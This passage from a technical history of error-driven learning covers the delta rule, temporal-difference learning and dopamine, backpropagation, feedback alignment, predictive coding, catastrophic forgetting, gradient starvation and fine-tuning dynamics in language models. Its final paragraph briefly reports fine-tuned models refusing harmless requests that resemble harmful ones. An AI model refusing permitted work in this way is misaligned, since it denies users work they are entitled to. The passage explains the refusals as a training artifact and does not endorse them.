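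Both weights start at 0, with variances of 1, no covariance and, for simplicity, no noise. One trial with both cues and a reward of 1 raises each weight to 0.5. The learner now knows that the weights add up to 1 but not how to divide that total. The variances are therefore 0.5, and the covariance is −0.5 because if one weight is higher than estimated, the other must be lower. Next, the light alone precedes the reward. The error is 0.5, and the formula multiplies it by 1 for the light and by −1 for the tone. The light's weight rises to 1 and the tone's falls to 0, even though the tone was absent.

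(The full model also lets the true weights drift over time, and in Dayan and Kakade's simulations the change takes several trials.)

The same equations can explain why animals learn more slowly about familiar cues. With one cue, a weight variance of 1 and a noise variance of 1, the first trial removes half the error. That trial also halves the weight variance, even if nothing follows the cue, so the next trial removes only a third of the error. Drift in the weight would partly restore the uncertainty. But the filter does not explain why an extinguished response returns after a rest, because its best estimate of the weight does not change between trials.

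Backward blocking occurs reliably in people, but Dayan and Kakade note that some animal experiments do not show it. They suggest that the necessary circuit may be unavailable in some parts of the brain, where learning would follow the ordinary delta rule. That could be true, but until someone identifies the circuit, the theory is compatible with either result.

Miller, Barnet and Grahame (1995) review the model's successes and failures in *Assessment of the Rescorla-Wagner Model* and conclude that it did a great deal of good by stimulating research. They warn, however, against treating it as correct or judging other models by whether they reproduce its predictions. The warning applies particularly to connectionist models, since one that matched the Rescorla-Wagner model exactly would share its failures. Siegel and Allan quote their remark that every newer model was highly complex, had a list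 of failures at least as long, or both.

### Predictions over time

The Rescorla–Wagner model treats a trial as a single event. It therefore makes no prediction about the effect of the interval between cue and outcome, which strongly affects how well animals learn. Sutton and Barto divide a trial into moments and let the prediction at each moment learn from the next one. This is temporal-difference learning, and its error is

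δₜ = rₜ + γVₜ₊₁ − Vₜ

Here rₜ is the reward at time t, Vₜ is the prediction at time t, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The target is the reward plus the discounted next prediction, and the output is the current prediction. Each weight changes in proportion to δ times either its current input or a fading record of its recent inputs. The fading record allows a cue's weight to change shortly after the cue ends. The reward is only a term in this calculation, and a system trained this way may or may not come to pursue it.

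As in Lucky's modem, part of the target is the system's own estimate, which lets learning spread backwards from the reward. Suppose a light stays on for two seconds and juice worth 1 arrives during the later one. Let each second have its own weight, starting at 0, with a learning rate of 0.5 and no discounting. On the first trial, the only error comes with the juice, and it raises the prediction for the later second to 0.5. On the second trial, the earlier second also has an error of 0.5, before any juice arrives, because a prediction of 0.5 now follows it, and this error raises its prediction to 0.25. With more trials, both predictions approach 1.

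The error then occurs when the light comes on instead of when the juice arrives. If the light comes on unexpectedly, the prediction jumps from 0 to 1, giving an error of 1. When the juice arrives, the error is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. If the juice does not come, the error at that moment is −1.

An animal can therefore learn about an earlier cue from a later one without any further reward. Suppose the light already predicts juice, and the experimenter now plays a tone before the light and withholds the juice. The step from tone to light produces a positive error, so the tone gains strength, at least until the animal learns that the juice has stopped. In the Rescorla–Wagner model, the trial has both cues and no outcome, so the error is negative. Animals do learn about the earlier cue in such experiments. This effect is called second-order conditioning, and Sutton and Barto include it among those their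 model simulates.

Temporal-difference learning still adds the predictions of all the cues present. *Statistical Models of Conditioning* (Dayan and Long, 1997) describes an experiment that this addition cannot explain. Animals first learn that a light predicts two rewards a few seconds apart. The experimenters then add a tone to the light and omit the second reward. Because the animals receive less reward than expected, the tone's prediction should become negative. It does if the two rewards were close together, but if they were far enough apart, animals come to expect a reward after the tone. Dayan and Long reproduced both outcomes in simulations by letting cues compete according to their reliability, so that the surprising omission made the tone easier to learn about.

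### Dopamine as the error signal

Wolfram Schultz had recorded the activity of dopamine cells in the midbrains of monkeys. An unexpected drop of juice made the cells fire in a burst. Once a cue reliably predicted the juice, they fired at the cue instead of the juice. If the juice then failed to come, their activity dipped at the time it was due. The errors in the example of the light and the juice follow the same pattern. In 1997 Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague argued in the journal *Science* that the cells broadcast the temporal-difference error, which other parts of the brain could use to learn predictions and actions.

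Dayan and Long more cautiously describe the activity as "consistent with" a model in which the cells signal such an error. The caution matters because a different computation could produce the same three responses. Dayan was also arguing that the temporal-difference rule was wrong about some kinds of reward learning, so the rule's match with dopamine activity did not extend to all animal behavior.

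Huijeong Jeong, Vijay Namboodiri and colleagues proposed a different computation in *Science* in 2022. In their account, an animal that receives a reward looks back for cues that preceded it more often than expected by chance, and dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning. The two theories predict the same results in many simple experiments but different results when rewards come at random times. If dopamine signals a prediction error, the dopamine response to these rewards should stay level or shrink as the animal gets used to them, but in the mice they tested, it grew.

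Lechen Qian, Naoshige Uchida and colleagues replied in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2025 with an experiment that gave mice extra rewards between trials. The dopamine response to the original cue fell when these rewards came without warning, but did not change when a second cue signaled them. The 2022 model did not account for this difference, but temporal-difference learning did, provided that its inputs represented the time between trials in a suitable way.

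That condition weakens the defence somewhat, because researchers who can choose the inputs after seeing the data can fit many patterns. Qian and colleagues partly addressed this worry by training recurrent networks (networks that carry information over time) on temporal-difference errors, and the networks developed similar representations by themselves. Their experiment counts against one rival theory but does not explain the growing response to random rewards, so the dispute remains open.

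## Backpropagation as a generalized delta rule, since 1974

The delta rule and its relatives in animal learning apply to weights that act directly on an output with a target. Hidden units have no target, a problem that Widrow's group tried and failed to solve in the 1960s.

Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985), in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, solved it without inventing targets for hidden units. They calculated how much the loss at the output would change if the input to a hidden unit changed slightly, and used that rate as the unit's error signal. They called the result the generalized delta rule, and most people now call it backpropagation. (Strictly, backpropagation is only the procedure that computes the gradient, and gradient descent then uses the gradient to change the weights.)

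### The error signal of a hidden unit

Each unit j computes a weighted sum of its inputs, sⱼ = Σᵢ wⱼᵢyᵢ, where yᵢ is the output of unit i in the layer below and wⱼᵢ is the weight from i to j. Its output is yⱼ = f(sⱼ), where the activation function f must be smooth enough to have a slope, f′. The loss E is again half the squared error, summed over the output units.

Define the error signal of any unit, hidden or not, as the rate at which the loss falls when the unit's sum rises:

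δⱼ = −∂E/∂sⱼ

Changing the weight wⱼᵢ by a small amount changes sⱼ by yᵢ times that amount. By the chain rule, the rate at which the loss falls as the weight rises is therefore δⱼyᵢ, and a step of gradient descent is

Δwⱼᵢ = η δⱼ yᵢ

This is the delta rule's form, error signal times incoming activity, and it holds for every weight in the network. Only the error signals remain to be found. An output unit has a target, so

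δⱼ = (tⱼ − yⱼ) f′(sⱼ)

A hidden unit affects the loss only through the units it feeds. If its output rises slightly, the sum of each unit k above it rises by wₖⱼ times as much, and the loss falls by δₖ times that. Adding up these effects and multiplying by the hidden unit's own slope gives

δⱼ = f′(sⱼ) Σₖ δₖ wₖⱼ

A training program can compute the error signals of the last layer, use them to compute those of the layer below, and continue down to the input.

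A chain of two linear units gives a simple example, because the slope of each unit is always 1. The input is 1, the first weight is 0.5 and the second is 2, so the hidden unit outputs 0.5 and the final output is 1. With a target of 2, the output error is 1. Multiplying this by the second weight gives the hidden unit's error, 1 × 2 = 2. At a learning rate of 0.1, the first weight rises by 0.1 × 2 × 1 = 0.2 to 0.7, and the second rises by 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.05 to 2.05. The output rises from 1 to 0.7 × 2.05 = 1.435.

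The change in the first weight alone would have produced 0.4 of the 0.435 rise, and the change in the second alone 0.025. The remaining 0.01 comes from changing both at once. The gradient does not include this 0.01, because each of its components is calculated with all the other weights held fixed. The omission is harmless here, but the omitted amount grows with the size of the step.

A hidden unit that feeds several units can receive conflicting errors. Suppose it feeds two output units through weights of 2 and 4, and their error signals are 1 and −0.5. The weighted sum is 2 × 1 + 4 × (−0.5) = 0, so the weights into the hidden unit do not change, even though both outputs are wrong. Any small change in the hidden unit's activation would help one output as much as it hurt the other.

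The backward pass takes about as much computation as the forward pass. Estimating the gradient by changing one weight slightly at a time and measuring the change in the loss would take a separate run of the network for every weight, or 552 billion runs per update for DeepSeek's model.

Linear units make the arithmetic easy, but a stack of them can compute no more than a single layer. The chain above, for example, computes the same function as a single weight of 0.5 × 2 = 1. A hard threshold doesn't work either, because its slope of zero would block every error signal passing through it. Rumelhart and his colleagues mostly used the logistic function, f(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), a smoothed threshold that rises from 0 to 1. Its slope is y(1 − y), where y is the unit's output, so the slope is 0.25 when the output is 0.5 and 0.09 when the output is 0.9. The weights of units with outputs near 0.5 therefore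 change most, which they believed made learning more stable.

The logistic function also weakens the error signal, because its slope is at most 0.25. Over ten logistic layers, these slopes reduce the signal to about one millionth of its original size or less, unless large weights make up for the loss. Many later networks use activation functions with a slope of 1 for positive inputs.

### The output error of a language model

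The slope causes a more immediate problem at a logistic output unit. If the output is 0.0001 and the target is 1, the unit is almost as wrong as it can be, but its error signal is only about 0.0001 because the slope is nearly zero. Hinton (1989), in *Connectionist Learning Procedures*, recommends a different loss, cross-entropy, for outputs that represent probabilities. Its derivative cancels the slope, so the error signal becomes the target minus the output, here 0.9999.

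Language models use the same loss, the negative logarithm of the correct token's probability. Its derivative cancels the slope of softmax in the same way, so the error signals for "The kettle is" were target minus probability: −0.67 for "boiling", +0.76 for "on" and −0.09 for "purple".

The logits are normally weighted sums of the last hidden layer's activities. The gradient step for each of these weights is the learning rate times (target − probability) times the incoming activity. This is Widrow and Hoff's rule with a probability in place of the weighted sum. Modern optimizers such as Muon then rescale the step.

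Below the logits, each error signal is a weighted sum. If a hidden unit feeds the three tokens through weights of 1, 2 and −1, the error arriving at it is −0.67 + 1.52 + 0.09, or about 0.94. In the larger K2 models, 250,624 token errors at each position combine in this way into one number per hidden unit. A language model also uses the same weights at every position in the text, so the training program adds up the weight changes from all positions. Hinton describes the same method for networks that run repeatedly over time.

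### Exclusive-or and other small tasks

The derivation shows only how to adjust the current weights to reduce the error. Researchers needed experiments to find out whether this would lead hidden units to represent anything useful, and exclusive-or was the natural first test.

In the version Rumelhart and colleagues used, each input is 0 or 1. One of their networks had a single hidden unit, and the inputs also connected directly to the output unit. Because a logistic unit can reach 0 or 1 only with infinite weights, they set the targets at 0.1 and 0.9. At a learning rate of 0.5, the network solved the task after 558 sweeps through the four patterns. Both inputs ended with weights of −6.4 to the hidden unit and −4.2 to the output unit. The hidden unit had a weight of −9.4 to the output unit, and the constant inputs added 2.2 to the hidden unit's sum and 6.3 to the output unit's. These weights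 give the following values.

| Inputs | Hidden unit's output | Sum at the output unit | Final output | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0.90 | −2.16 | 0.10 | 0.1 |
| 0 and 1, or 1 and 0 | 0.01 | 1.96 | 0.88 | 0.9 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.00 | −2.10 | 0.11 | 0.1 |

The output unit is on by default. Two active inputs turn it off, but one is not enough. The hidden unit comes on only when both inputs are off, and it then turns the output off too. A designer would more likely have added a unit that detects when both inputs are on, like the product input that lets a single layer solve the problem. Training produced the opposite detector, although no one had specified which feature the hidden unit should detect.

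If all the weights start equal, hidden units in the same layer get identical errors and stay identical throughout training, so the group started from small random weights. They also added a fraction, usually about 0.9, of the previous weight change to each new one. This technique, called momentum, is an early form of the way Muon blends each gradient with previous ones.

Training failed twice in hundreds of runs on exclusive-or. Both times, the network had two hidden units and no direct connections from input to output, and it ended at the same local minimum, a point from which every small step makes the loss worse. It answered two patterns correctly and gave 0.5 for the other two. After 6,587 presentations of each pattern, further training only made the weights larger. With a learning rate of 0.5 instead of 0.25, the network escaped the minimum.

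More hidden units made learning faster. Yves Chauvin, a student in the group, found that the average number of presentations needed fell from about 245 with two hidden units to about 120 with 32. With eight hidden units, raising the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.75 cut the number from about 450 to 68, but higher rates made training unstable.

In the encoding task, exactly one of eight inputs is on, and the network has to turn on the matching output using only three hidden units. The target is a copy of the input, so nobody has to label anything. Three on-or-off units have exactly eight combinations, so the obvious solution is to number the inputs in binary. The network often did this, but in the run that the group reported in detail, four of the eight codes included a hidden unit with a value of about 0.5.

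A harder version passed four patterns through one hidden unit, which had to take a different value for each. After 5,226 presentations at a learning rate of 0.05, the unit's outputs were about 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1. Four further hidden units turned these values back into separate answers.

The tasks above test only patterns the network has already seen. In *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) also tested generalization, using two family trees with the same structure, one English and one Italian, each with twelve people. The input was a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "has aunt", and the target was the person or people who fit. There were 104 such facts. After 1,500 sweeps through 100 of them, the network answered the other four correctly.

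Every person had a separate input unit, so the input didn't indicate that Colin was English or which generation he belonged to. But the people's input units fed only six hidden units, and after training, one of these mainly distinguished English from Italian, another tracked generation, and a third tracked the branch of the family. An English person and their Italian counterpart got similar patterns in the other units, so what the network learned from one tree carried over to the other. The hidden units are better evidence than the answers to only four test questions, because they show why those answers were right.

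### Who discovered it

Several people developed backpropagation independently. The 1985 report credits David Parker, who called his version "learning-logic", and Yann Le Cun, who had studied a roughly similar scheme. Hinton also credits Paul Werbos. Werbos developed the method in his doctoral work, completed in 1974, but repeatedly struggled to publish it until the early 1980s. Rumelhart derived the method again around 1982 without knowing of this work.

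The mathematics of backpropagation is older than its use in neural networks. Henry Kelley and Arthur Bryson used related calculations in the early 1960s to find the best controls for a system that changes over time, such as an aircraft in flight. In the 1970s the Finnish mathematician Seppo Linnainmaa published the general procedure for computing derivatives backwards through any chain of calculations. Rosenblatt had used the phrase "back-propagating error correction" in 1962, but his units had hard thresholds and he had no way to carry it out. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams came later, but their experiments persuaded many researchers that hidden units could learn useful features, which a derivation alone could not have shown.

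### What the generalization gave up

For a single layer of linear units, the squared error has one lowest point, and a small enough learning rate will lead to it. Hidden units remove this guarantee. In their 1986 paper, Rumelhart and colleagues call local minima the method's most obvious drawback, but report encountering poor ones only in networks with barely enough connections for the task. Adding connections seemed to provide a way around them.

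Hinton considered speed the more serious problem. In 1989 he estimated that training time on an ordinary computer grew with the cube of the number of weights, because a bigger network needed longer passes, more examples and more updates, each roughly in proportion to its size. He concluded that backpropagation in its current form was inadequate for larger tasks. The last of his three factors has not held up. DeepSeek made about 447,000 updates to a model with 552 billion weights, which is less than one update per million weights. (Hinton did warn that his estimate was empirical and depended on the task.)

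The other loss is that a weight change can depend on weights elsewhere in the network. In a single layer, the change depends on the input on that weight and the error of the unit it feeds. But a hidden unit's error is a sum of errors from above, each multiplied by the weight on a connection leading out of the unit. In the chain of two units, the change in the first weight depended on the second weight, which was 2. The 1985 report claims that backpropagation still needs only "locally available information", which is true in one sense, since every signal travels along an existing connection.

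To send errors backwards, backpropagation uses the weights of the forward connections, which a computer can look up. In a brain, the corresponding weight is the strength of a synapse on another cell, and an ordinary synapse carries signals one way. Stephen Grossberg named this the weight transport problem. Francis Crick pointed out that the method seemed to need information to travel rapidly back along the axon, the fibre that carries a neuron's output. Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2016), in *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning*, note that cells do move substances backwards along axons, but orders of magnitude too slowly.

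A separate set of connections could carry the errors instead, but each would have to match the strength of its forward partner, even as that strength changed. Brains have many two-way connections between areas, but neuroscientists do not believe they match this precisely. Hinton added that a neuron would have to send errors backwards in strict proportion while sending activity forwards through a curved function, and he knew of no evidence for this. The inventors mostly accepted the point. The 1986 paper says that the method in its current form "is not a plausible model of learning in brains."

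### Feedback through random weights

Lillicrap and his colleagues found that the backward weights do not have to match the forward ones. Their method, feedback alignment, sends the error to the hidden layer through fixed random weights, and the forward weights adapt to them.

A chain of two linear units shows how this can happen. Suppose the input is 1, the first weight 0, the second weight −0.5, the target 2 and the learning rate 0.1. To update the first weight, backpropagation would multiply the error by −0.5, but feedback alignment multiplies it by a fixed number, here 1, which has the wrong sign. The first weight therefore rises when it should fall, and after three updates the output has fallen from 0 to −0.23. But the hidden unit's output and the error are now both positive, so the ordinary delta rule raises the second weight. After six updates the second weight is about 0.18, the same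 sign as the feedback weight, so the first weight now changes in the right direction and the output rises towards 2.

In larger networks, the feedback must point within 90 degrees of the direction that backpropagation would choose. Lillicrap and colleagues trained a linear network in which the angle started near 90 degrees and shrank during training, but never reached zero. On a standard set of handwritten digits, feedback alignment misclassified an average of 2.1 percent of the test images over 20 runs, compared with 2.4 percent for backpropagation. When the group randomly deleted half the forward and half the feedback connections, feedback alignment still misclassified only 2.4 percent.

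Handwritten digits are an easy test, and these networks were shallow. *Deep Learning With Asymmetric Connections and Hebbian Updates* notes that the method gets worse as networks get deeper. Rescaling the activity in each layer recovers much of the lost performance for some designs, but the errors then have to pass back through the rescaling, which is a complicated calculation for neurons. So feedback alignment weakens the claim that a layered brain needs matched connections to learn from errors, but it doesn't show that random connections would be good enough in a brain with many layers.

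### Changing the activity before the weights

Prospective configuration, a theory from 2024, departs further from backpropagation. Its proponents argue that the brain does not approximate backpropagation and in some respects learns better than backpropagation does. In their account, feedback first changes the neurons' activity until it fits the correct output, and the weights then change to make that activity more likely next time.

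They illustrate the difference with a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells the salmon but hears nothing because of an ear injury. Suppose the sight is an input of 1 to a single hidden unit, which feeds one output for the sound and one for the smell. All three weights are 1, and the targets are 0 for the sound and 1 for the smell.

With backpropagation, the errors are −1 for the sound, 0 for the smell and −1 for the hidden unit. At a learning rate of 0.1, the weight into the hidden unit and the weight from it to the sound both fall to 0.9. Next time the bear expects 0.81 of the sound and 0.9 of the smell, although its prediction of the smell had been right. Correcting the sound prediction made the smell prediction worse because both depend on the hidden unit.

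In prospective configuration, the outputs are held at their targets while the hidden unit settles at ⅔, the value that minimizes the sum of the squared errors throughout the network. The errors are then −⅔ for the sound, +⅓ for the smell and −⅓ for the hidden unit. The weight into the hidden unit falls, but the positive error raises the weight to the smell, so the two changes nearly cancel in their effect on the smell. After one update at the same learning rate, the smell output is 0.99 and the sound output is 0.92. Compared with backpropagation, the sound output moves less than half as far, but the smell output falls less than a third as much per unit of change in the sound output.

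In the proponents' simulations, this advantage was clearest under conditions that animals face, such as learning from one example at a time, alternating between tasks, or coping with a changing environment. Unlike an ordinary delta rule, the theory can also explain some experiments in which animals learn about absent cues, because feedback can activate a hidden unit that stands for the missing cue.

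However, the theory does not remove the weight transport problem, because the networks in these simulations have equal forward and backward weights. Both weights in a pair change by the same amount, so they stay equal if they start equal, and a gradual decay of all weights could bring unequal ones together. This is a weaker requirement than copying weights across the brain. Letting the activity settle before every update is also slow on ordinary computers.

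### Results at scale

The networks in the river example are predictive coding networks. Each layer predicts the activity of the next, and the weights change to reduce local prediction errors. The doctoral thesis *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding (2025)* describes the main challenge for such methods as getting past ten layers on large datasets such as the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, "let alone large language models".

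Eight months later, Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026) reported in *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation* that they had trained a ten-layer network on full-size ImageNet images. The correct label was missing from the network's five best guesses for 13.23 percent of test images, compared with 12.2 percent for the same design trained with backpropagation. They believe nobody had trained a predictive coding network, or used equilibrium propagation, at this scale before.

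Equilibrium propagation nudges the outputs slightly instead of holding them at their targets, lets the network settle, and divides the resulting local errors by the size of the nudge. The version that worked best nudges the outputs once towards the target and once away from it, then compares the two settled states. As the nudge shrinks, the weight changes approach those of backpropagation. In the river example, a tiny nudge gives errors of −1, 0 and −1 after the division, the same errors as backpropagation.

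This makes the result some evidence against the idea that departing from backpropagation is an advantage. Kerjan and colleagues also tried clamping, which moves the outputs a fixed fraction of the way to their targets and holds them there. In the river example, even slight clamping produces errors in the same proportions as prospective configuration, with a positive error for the smell. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, a five-layer network learned about equally well with clamping and nudging. On a reduced version of ImageNet, nudging did significantly better. Results from one small network are not conclusive, but in this comparison staying close to the gradient mattered more on the harder task.

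Innocenti and others, cited by Kerjan and his colleagues, trained predictive coding networks of up to 128 layers, but only on handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing. Nobody has yet combined great depth with a large dataset, and a ten-layer image classifier is much smaller and simpler than a language model. In their survey *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, Al Mubasher and Awad (2026) find that designers have tried many new ways for networks to compute, but the largest systems still learn through backpropagation or methods closely derived from it.

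They attribute part of this to hardware. Current AI chips are fast at multiplying large blocks of numbers, which is what backpropagation needs, but they use their capacity poorly when many small local updates happen at different times. A local rule might therefore do better on other machines. Kerjan and his colleagues ran their experiments on ordinary graphics processors and say it remains unclear whether a physical device could carry out the settling efficiently.

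## What error-driven updates do in deep networks, 1989–2026

Backpropagation computes an error signal for every weight, but each weight affects the network's answers to many inputs. A change that corrects one answer therefore alters others, which may become more or less accurate.

### How one example changes other answers

A single linear unit can be trained on one input without changing its output for another if the two do not overlap, as with (1, 0) and (0, 1). In a network with hidden units, training on one of these inputs can also change the output for the other.

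Suppose the chain of two linear units with weights of 0.5 and 2 has a second input, also connected to the hidden unit with a weight of 0.5. Setting either input to 1 and the other to 0 gives an output of 1. One update on the first input, with a target of 2 and a learning rate of 0.1, raises that input's weight to 0.7 and the output weight to 2.05. The second input's weight stays at 0.5, but the output for that input rises from 1 to 0.5 × 2.05 = 1.025.

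To first order, meaning for a small enough step, training on x with target t changes the output for another input x′ by

Δf(x′) ≈ η × (t − f(x)) × K(x′, x)

K, usually called the neural tangent kernel, is a sum over all the weights in the network. Each weight contributes the rate at which it changes f(x) multiplied by the rate at which it changes f(x′). In the example, the output weight changes both outputs at a rate of 0.5, so it contributes 0.25. The other two weights contribute nothing, because each affects only one of the outputs. The predicted rise is 0.1 × 1 × 0.25 = 0.025. In a single layer, the rates are the inputs themselves, so K is the overlap between the two inputs. In a deep network, K measures how similarly weight changes affect the outputs for the two inputs, and it depends on the current weights.

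Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, applied a version of this formula to networks with softmax outputs. They trained a small network on handwritten digits. An update on an image of a 4 raised the probability of "4" for other images of 4s and for images of 9s, which look similar, but barely affected predictions for digits that look different. As these effects accumulated over many updates, the network gave images of 4s a noticeably higher probability of being 9s. The same happened with 5 and 3, and with 8 and 5.

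K also allows a network to answer questions it has never seen. In Rumelhart's experiment, K let learning carry over from one family tree to the other. The same similarity causes interference when two inputs need different answers.

### Catastrophic interference

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed in 1989 how severe interference can be. French (1999) recounts their experiment in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*. They taught a network the 17 sums that involve adding one, such as 1 + 6 and 6 + 1, until it answered all of them correctly. They then trained it only on the 17 sums that involve adding two. Within five passes, its score on the first set had fallen from 100 to 20 percent. After five more it was 1 percent, and after 15 it was zero.

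Sums share digits and hidden units, so K between them is large, and the errors on the new sums were also large. Mixing old sums into the training would have produced opposing errors, but none were included.

When people learn a second list of word pairs, they forget the first much more gradually than networks do. Rats may forget more like networks. French describes an experiment in which rats learned to expect food after 40 seconds, then after 8, and then after 40 again. They adjusted to the last change no faster than to the one before, as if nothing of the original learning remained. Rats that had learned both intervals together could switch between them quickly.

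A network that gives wrong answers on old material may still retain some of what it learned. When researchers measured how long networks took to relearn the material, the networks often, but not always, needed little retraining.

Most early remedies reduced the overlap between the hidden patterns for different inputs, for instance by letting only a few hidden units respond to each. This reduced forgetting but also made the networks worse at generalizing, which is consistent with the formula, since a smaller K weakens helpful influences along with harmful ones. In 1993, Ken McRae and Phil Hetherington pretrained a network on random samples from a highly structured domain and found that new examples from the domain no longer caused catastrophic interference, presumably because they resembled what the network had already learned. Pretraining should likewise help limit forgetting when a language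 model is fine-tuned, but only on material that fits the old patterns. According to the review *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), deep networks still forget catastrophically when they train on something new.

### Strong regularities first

K describes a single update, but it changes during training, which makes the course of learning much harder to calculate. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) calculated it for deep networks of linear units in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*. Such a network can compute only what a single linear layer can, but it learns in a different order.

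They divided the training data into independent regularities, each of which links a pattern of inputs to a pattern of outputs. In a table of living things and their properties, for example, the difference between plants and animals is a strong regularity because it affects many entries, while the difference between a robin and a canary is a weak one. (Formally, the strength s is a singular value of the matrix of correlations between inputs and outputs.)

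For each regularity, the network has a weight a into the hidden layer and a weight b out of it. Their product u = ab is how much of the regularity the network has learned, and training moves u towards s. As in the chain of two units, the error signal for each weight has to pass through the other weight. If a and b start equal, then

τ du/dt = 2u(s − u)

where τ is 1 divided by the learning rate. The factor s − u is the error from the delta rule. The factor u comes from depth. At the start it is close to zero, because tiny weights in one layer let almost no error through to the other, so learning is slow. It speeds up as the weights grow and stops when the error has gone. The time this takes is roughly inverse to s.

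Suppose one regularity has a strength of 4, another has a strength of 1, and u starts at 0.001 for both. The strong one is half learned after about 1.04τ and the weak one after 3.45τ. When the network has learned 90 percent of the strong regularity, it has learned only 1.4 percent of the weak one. The loss therefore drops suddenly, stays almost level, and drops again. A single layer trained on the same data would follow τ du/dt = s − u and would have half learned both regularities after about 0.69τ.

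The solution assumes special starting weights and uncorrelated inputs of equal variance. Simulations from small random weights followed the predicted curves closely. So did a network with nonlinear activation functions trained on the same data, although Saxe and colleagues warned that this match probably depended on the problem.

Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, extend the idea to other architectures, including the attention layers of language models. In their account, a network first learns solutions that need few hidden units or attention heads, then moves in stages to solutions that need more. Between stages, training slows near a saddle point, where the gradient is almost zero but the loss still decreases in some directions. Proving that this pattern continues throughout the training of a deeper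 network remained an open problem in *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025).

Language models learn in a similar order. *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) cites work by Chang and Bergen, who found that early in training, models form a small subnetwork that predicts the next token from the current one alone. The 2026 paper cautions that simple patterns may come first just because they are more common in the data.

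### Gradient starvation

In Saxe's solution, each regularity has its own error, so the network learns each one independently. But in most data, several features appear in the same example and share one error. Once the network has used one feature to remove that error, it learns little about the others.

A classifier that gives the correct class a probability of 0.5 has an error of 0.5. Suppose an easy feature then raises the logit for that class to 5, with the alternative at 0. The probability rises to 0.993 and the error falls to 0.007, which makes the gradient for every other feature in the example about 75 times smaller.

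*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for cases where frequent features slow the learning of rare ones. Pezeshki and colleagues formally defined it in *Gradient Starvation* (2020), where one feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. They proved that this happens with cross-entropy loss for two coupled features of unequal strength, in a simplified network with fixed hidden features. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) points out that the proof concerns the end of training and does not show gradients shrinking before then.

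The effect can be abrupt. Pezeshki's group trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two crescents of points. When no straight line could separate them, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When a slight shift opened a narrow gap between the crescents, it relied on the horizontal coordinate alone. Neither longer training nor switching to the Adam optimizer made it use the other coordinate again.

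They also trained a network to tell handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9, with each digit coloured red or green. Colour matched the label in 90 percent of one half of the training data and 80 percent of the other, but in only 10 percent of the test data. The table gives the accuracy on the training and test data.

| Training | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard cross-entropy | 91.1% | 23.7% |
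| With a penalty on large logits | 70.0% | 68.4% |
| Standard, on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

The penalty stops the network from becoming very confident on the basis of colour, which leaves some error from which it can learn shape. The network still learns colour. On images with colour but no digit, both coloured-digit networks scored 9.4 percent. Pezeshki and colleagues caution that they tuned all the methods with access to the test data, so the scores show that the penalty can help but don't measure how well it would work on an unknown shift.

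These digits are not a clean case of starvation, however, because colour was the better predictor as well as the easier one. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so shape could predict at most 75 percent of them, while colour predicted about 85 percent in training. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) provides a fairer test, using data in which every feature predicts the label perfectly. The networks still classified perfectly when all the complex features were scrambled, but fell to chance when only the simplest feature was scrambled.

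This resembles Kamin's blocking, where the cues also share an error. Kamin's rats learned about the light when a stronger shock created a new error, and examples that contradict a shortcut likewise create a new error for a network. In one strongly imbalanced setting in *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026), these counterexamples produced about 9 to 17 times as much gradient as the examples that fit the shortcut. But some one-layer models never resolved the conflict between the two kinds of examples, so an error does not guarantee that a network can learn the better feature.

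The parallel is weaker in explaining why one predictor wins. Kamin trained one cue first, whereas a network usually receives all the features at once. Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, two equally noticeable cues trained together from the start would share the credit. In a deep network, however, a small difference in strength can cause one feature to be learned much earlier than another, as in Saxe's equations. The theory of conditioning also takes the cues as given, whereas a network has to learn to detect features and can lose that ability. In the vision models examined in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025), earlier layers mostly helped to encode the shortcut, and later layers were responsible for forgetting the useful feature. Cross-entropy also never reduces the error to exactly zero, so a starved feature may still grow very slowly.

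Starvation does no harm if the easy feature stays reliable after training, and it may even keep a network from fitting accidental details. It did a lot of harm on a set of celebrity photographs in which blond men made up 0.85 percent of the training images. A network trained to recognize hair colour was right 94.6 percent of the time overall but only 40.4 percent of the time for blond men, its worst group. A version of the logit penalty raised accuracy for blond men to 83.2 percent and lowered overall accuracy to 91.6 percent.

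### Fine-tuning a language model

In supervised fine-tuning, the influence formula applies to whole answers. Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned small language models, with 410 million to 2.8 billion weights, on 5,000 questions. Every 25 updates, they measured the probability of several answers to 500 of these questions, including answers that were never targets.

The target answers became steadily more probable. Rephrased versions of them also became more probable at first, because the models treated them as similar, but later became less so. Probabilities must add up to 1, so raising the target's probability also pushes the others down. As the error on the target shrank, so did its upward effect on similar answers, until the downward effect was larger. Random strings of words, which had little similarity to the target, became less probable from the beginning.

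The probability of one group of wrong answers kept rising during training. These were correct answers to other questions in the training set, and some of what the models learned from them carried over to questions they did not fit. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this is why fine-tuned models sometimes hallucinate by borrowing a fact or phrase from an unrelated answer. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because they measured probabilities rather than hallucinations.

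Models that refuse harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones may have a similar problem. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) analyses such refusals with the same formula, but only for the first token of the reply, since the rest of the reply depends heavily on it.

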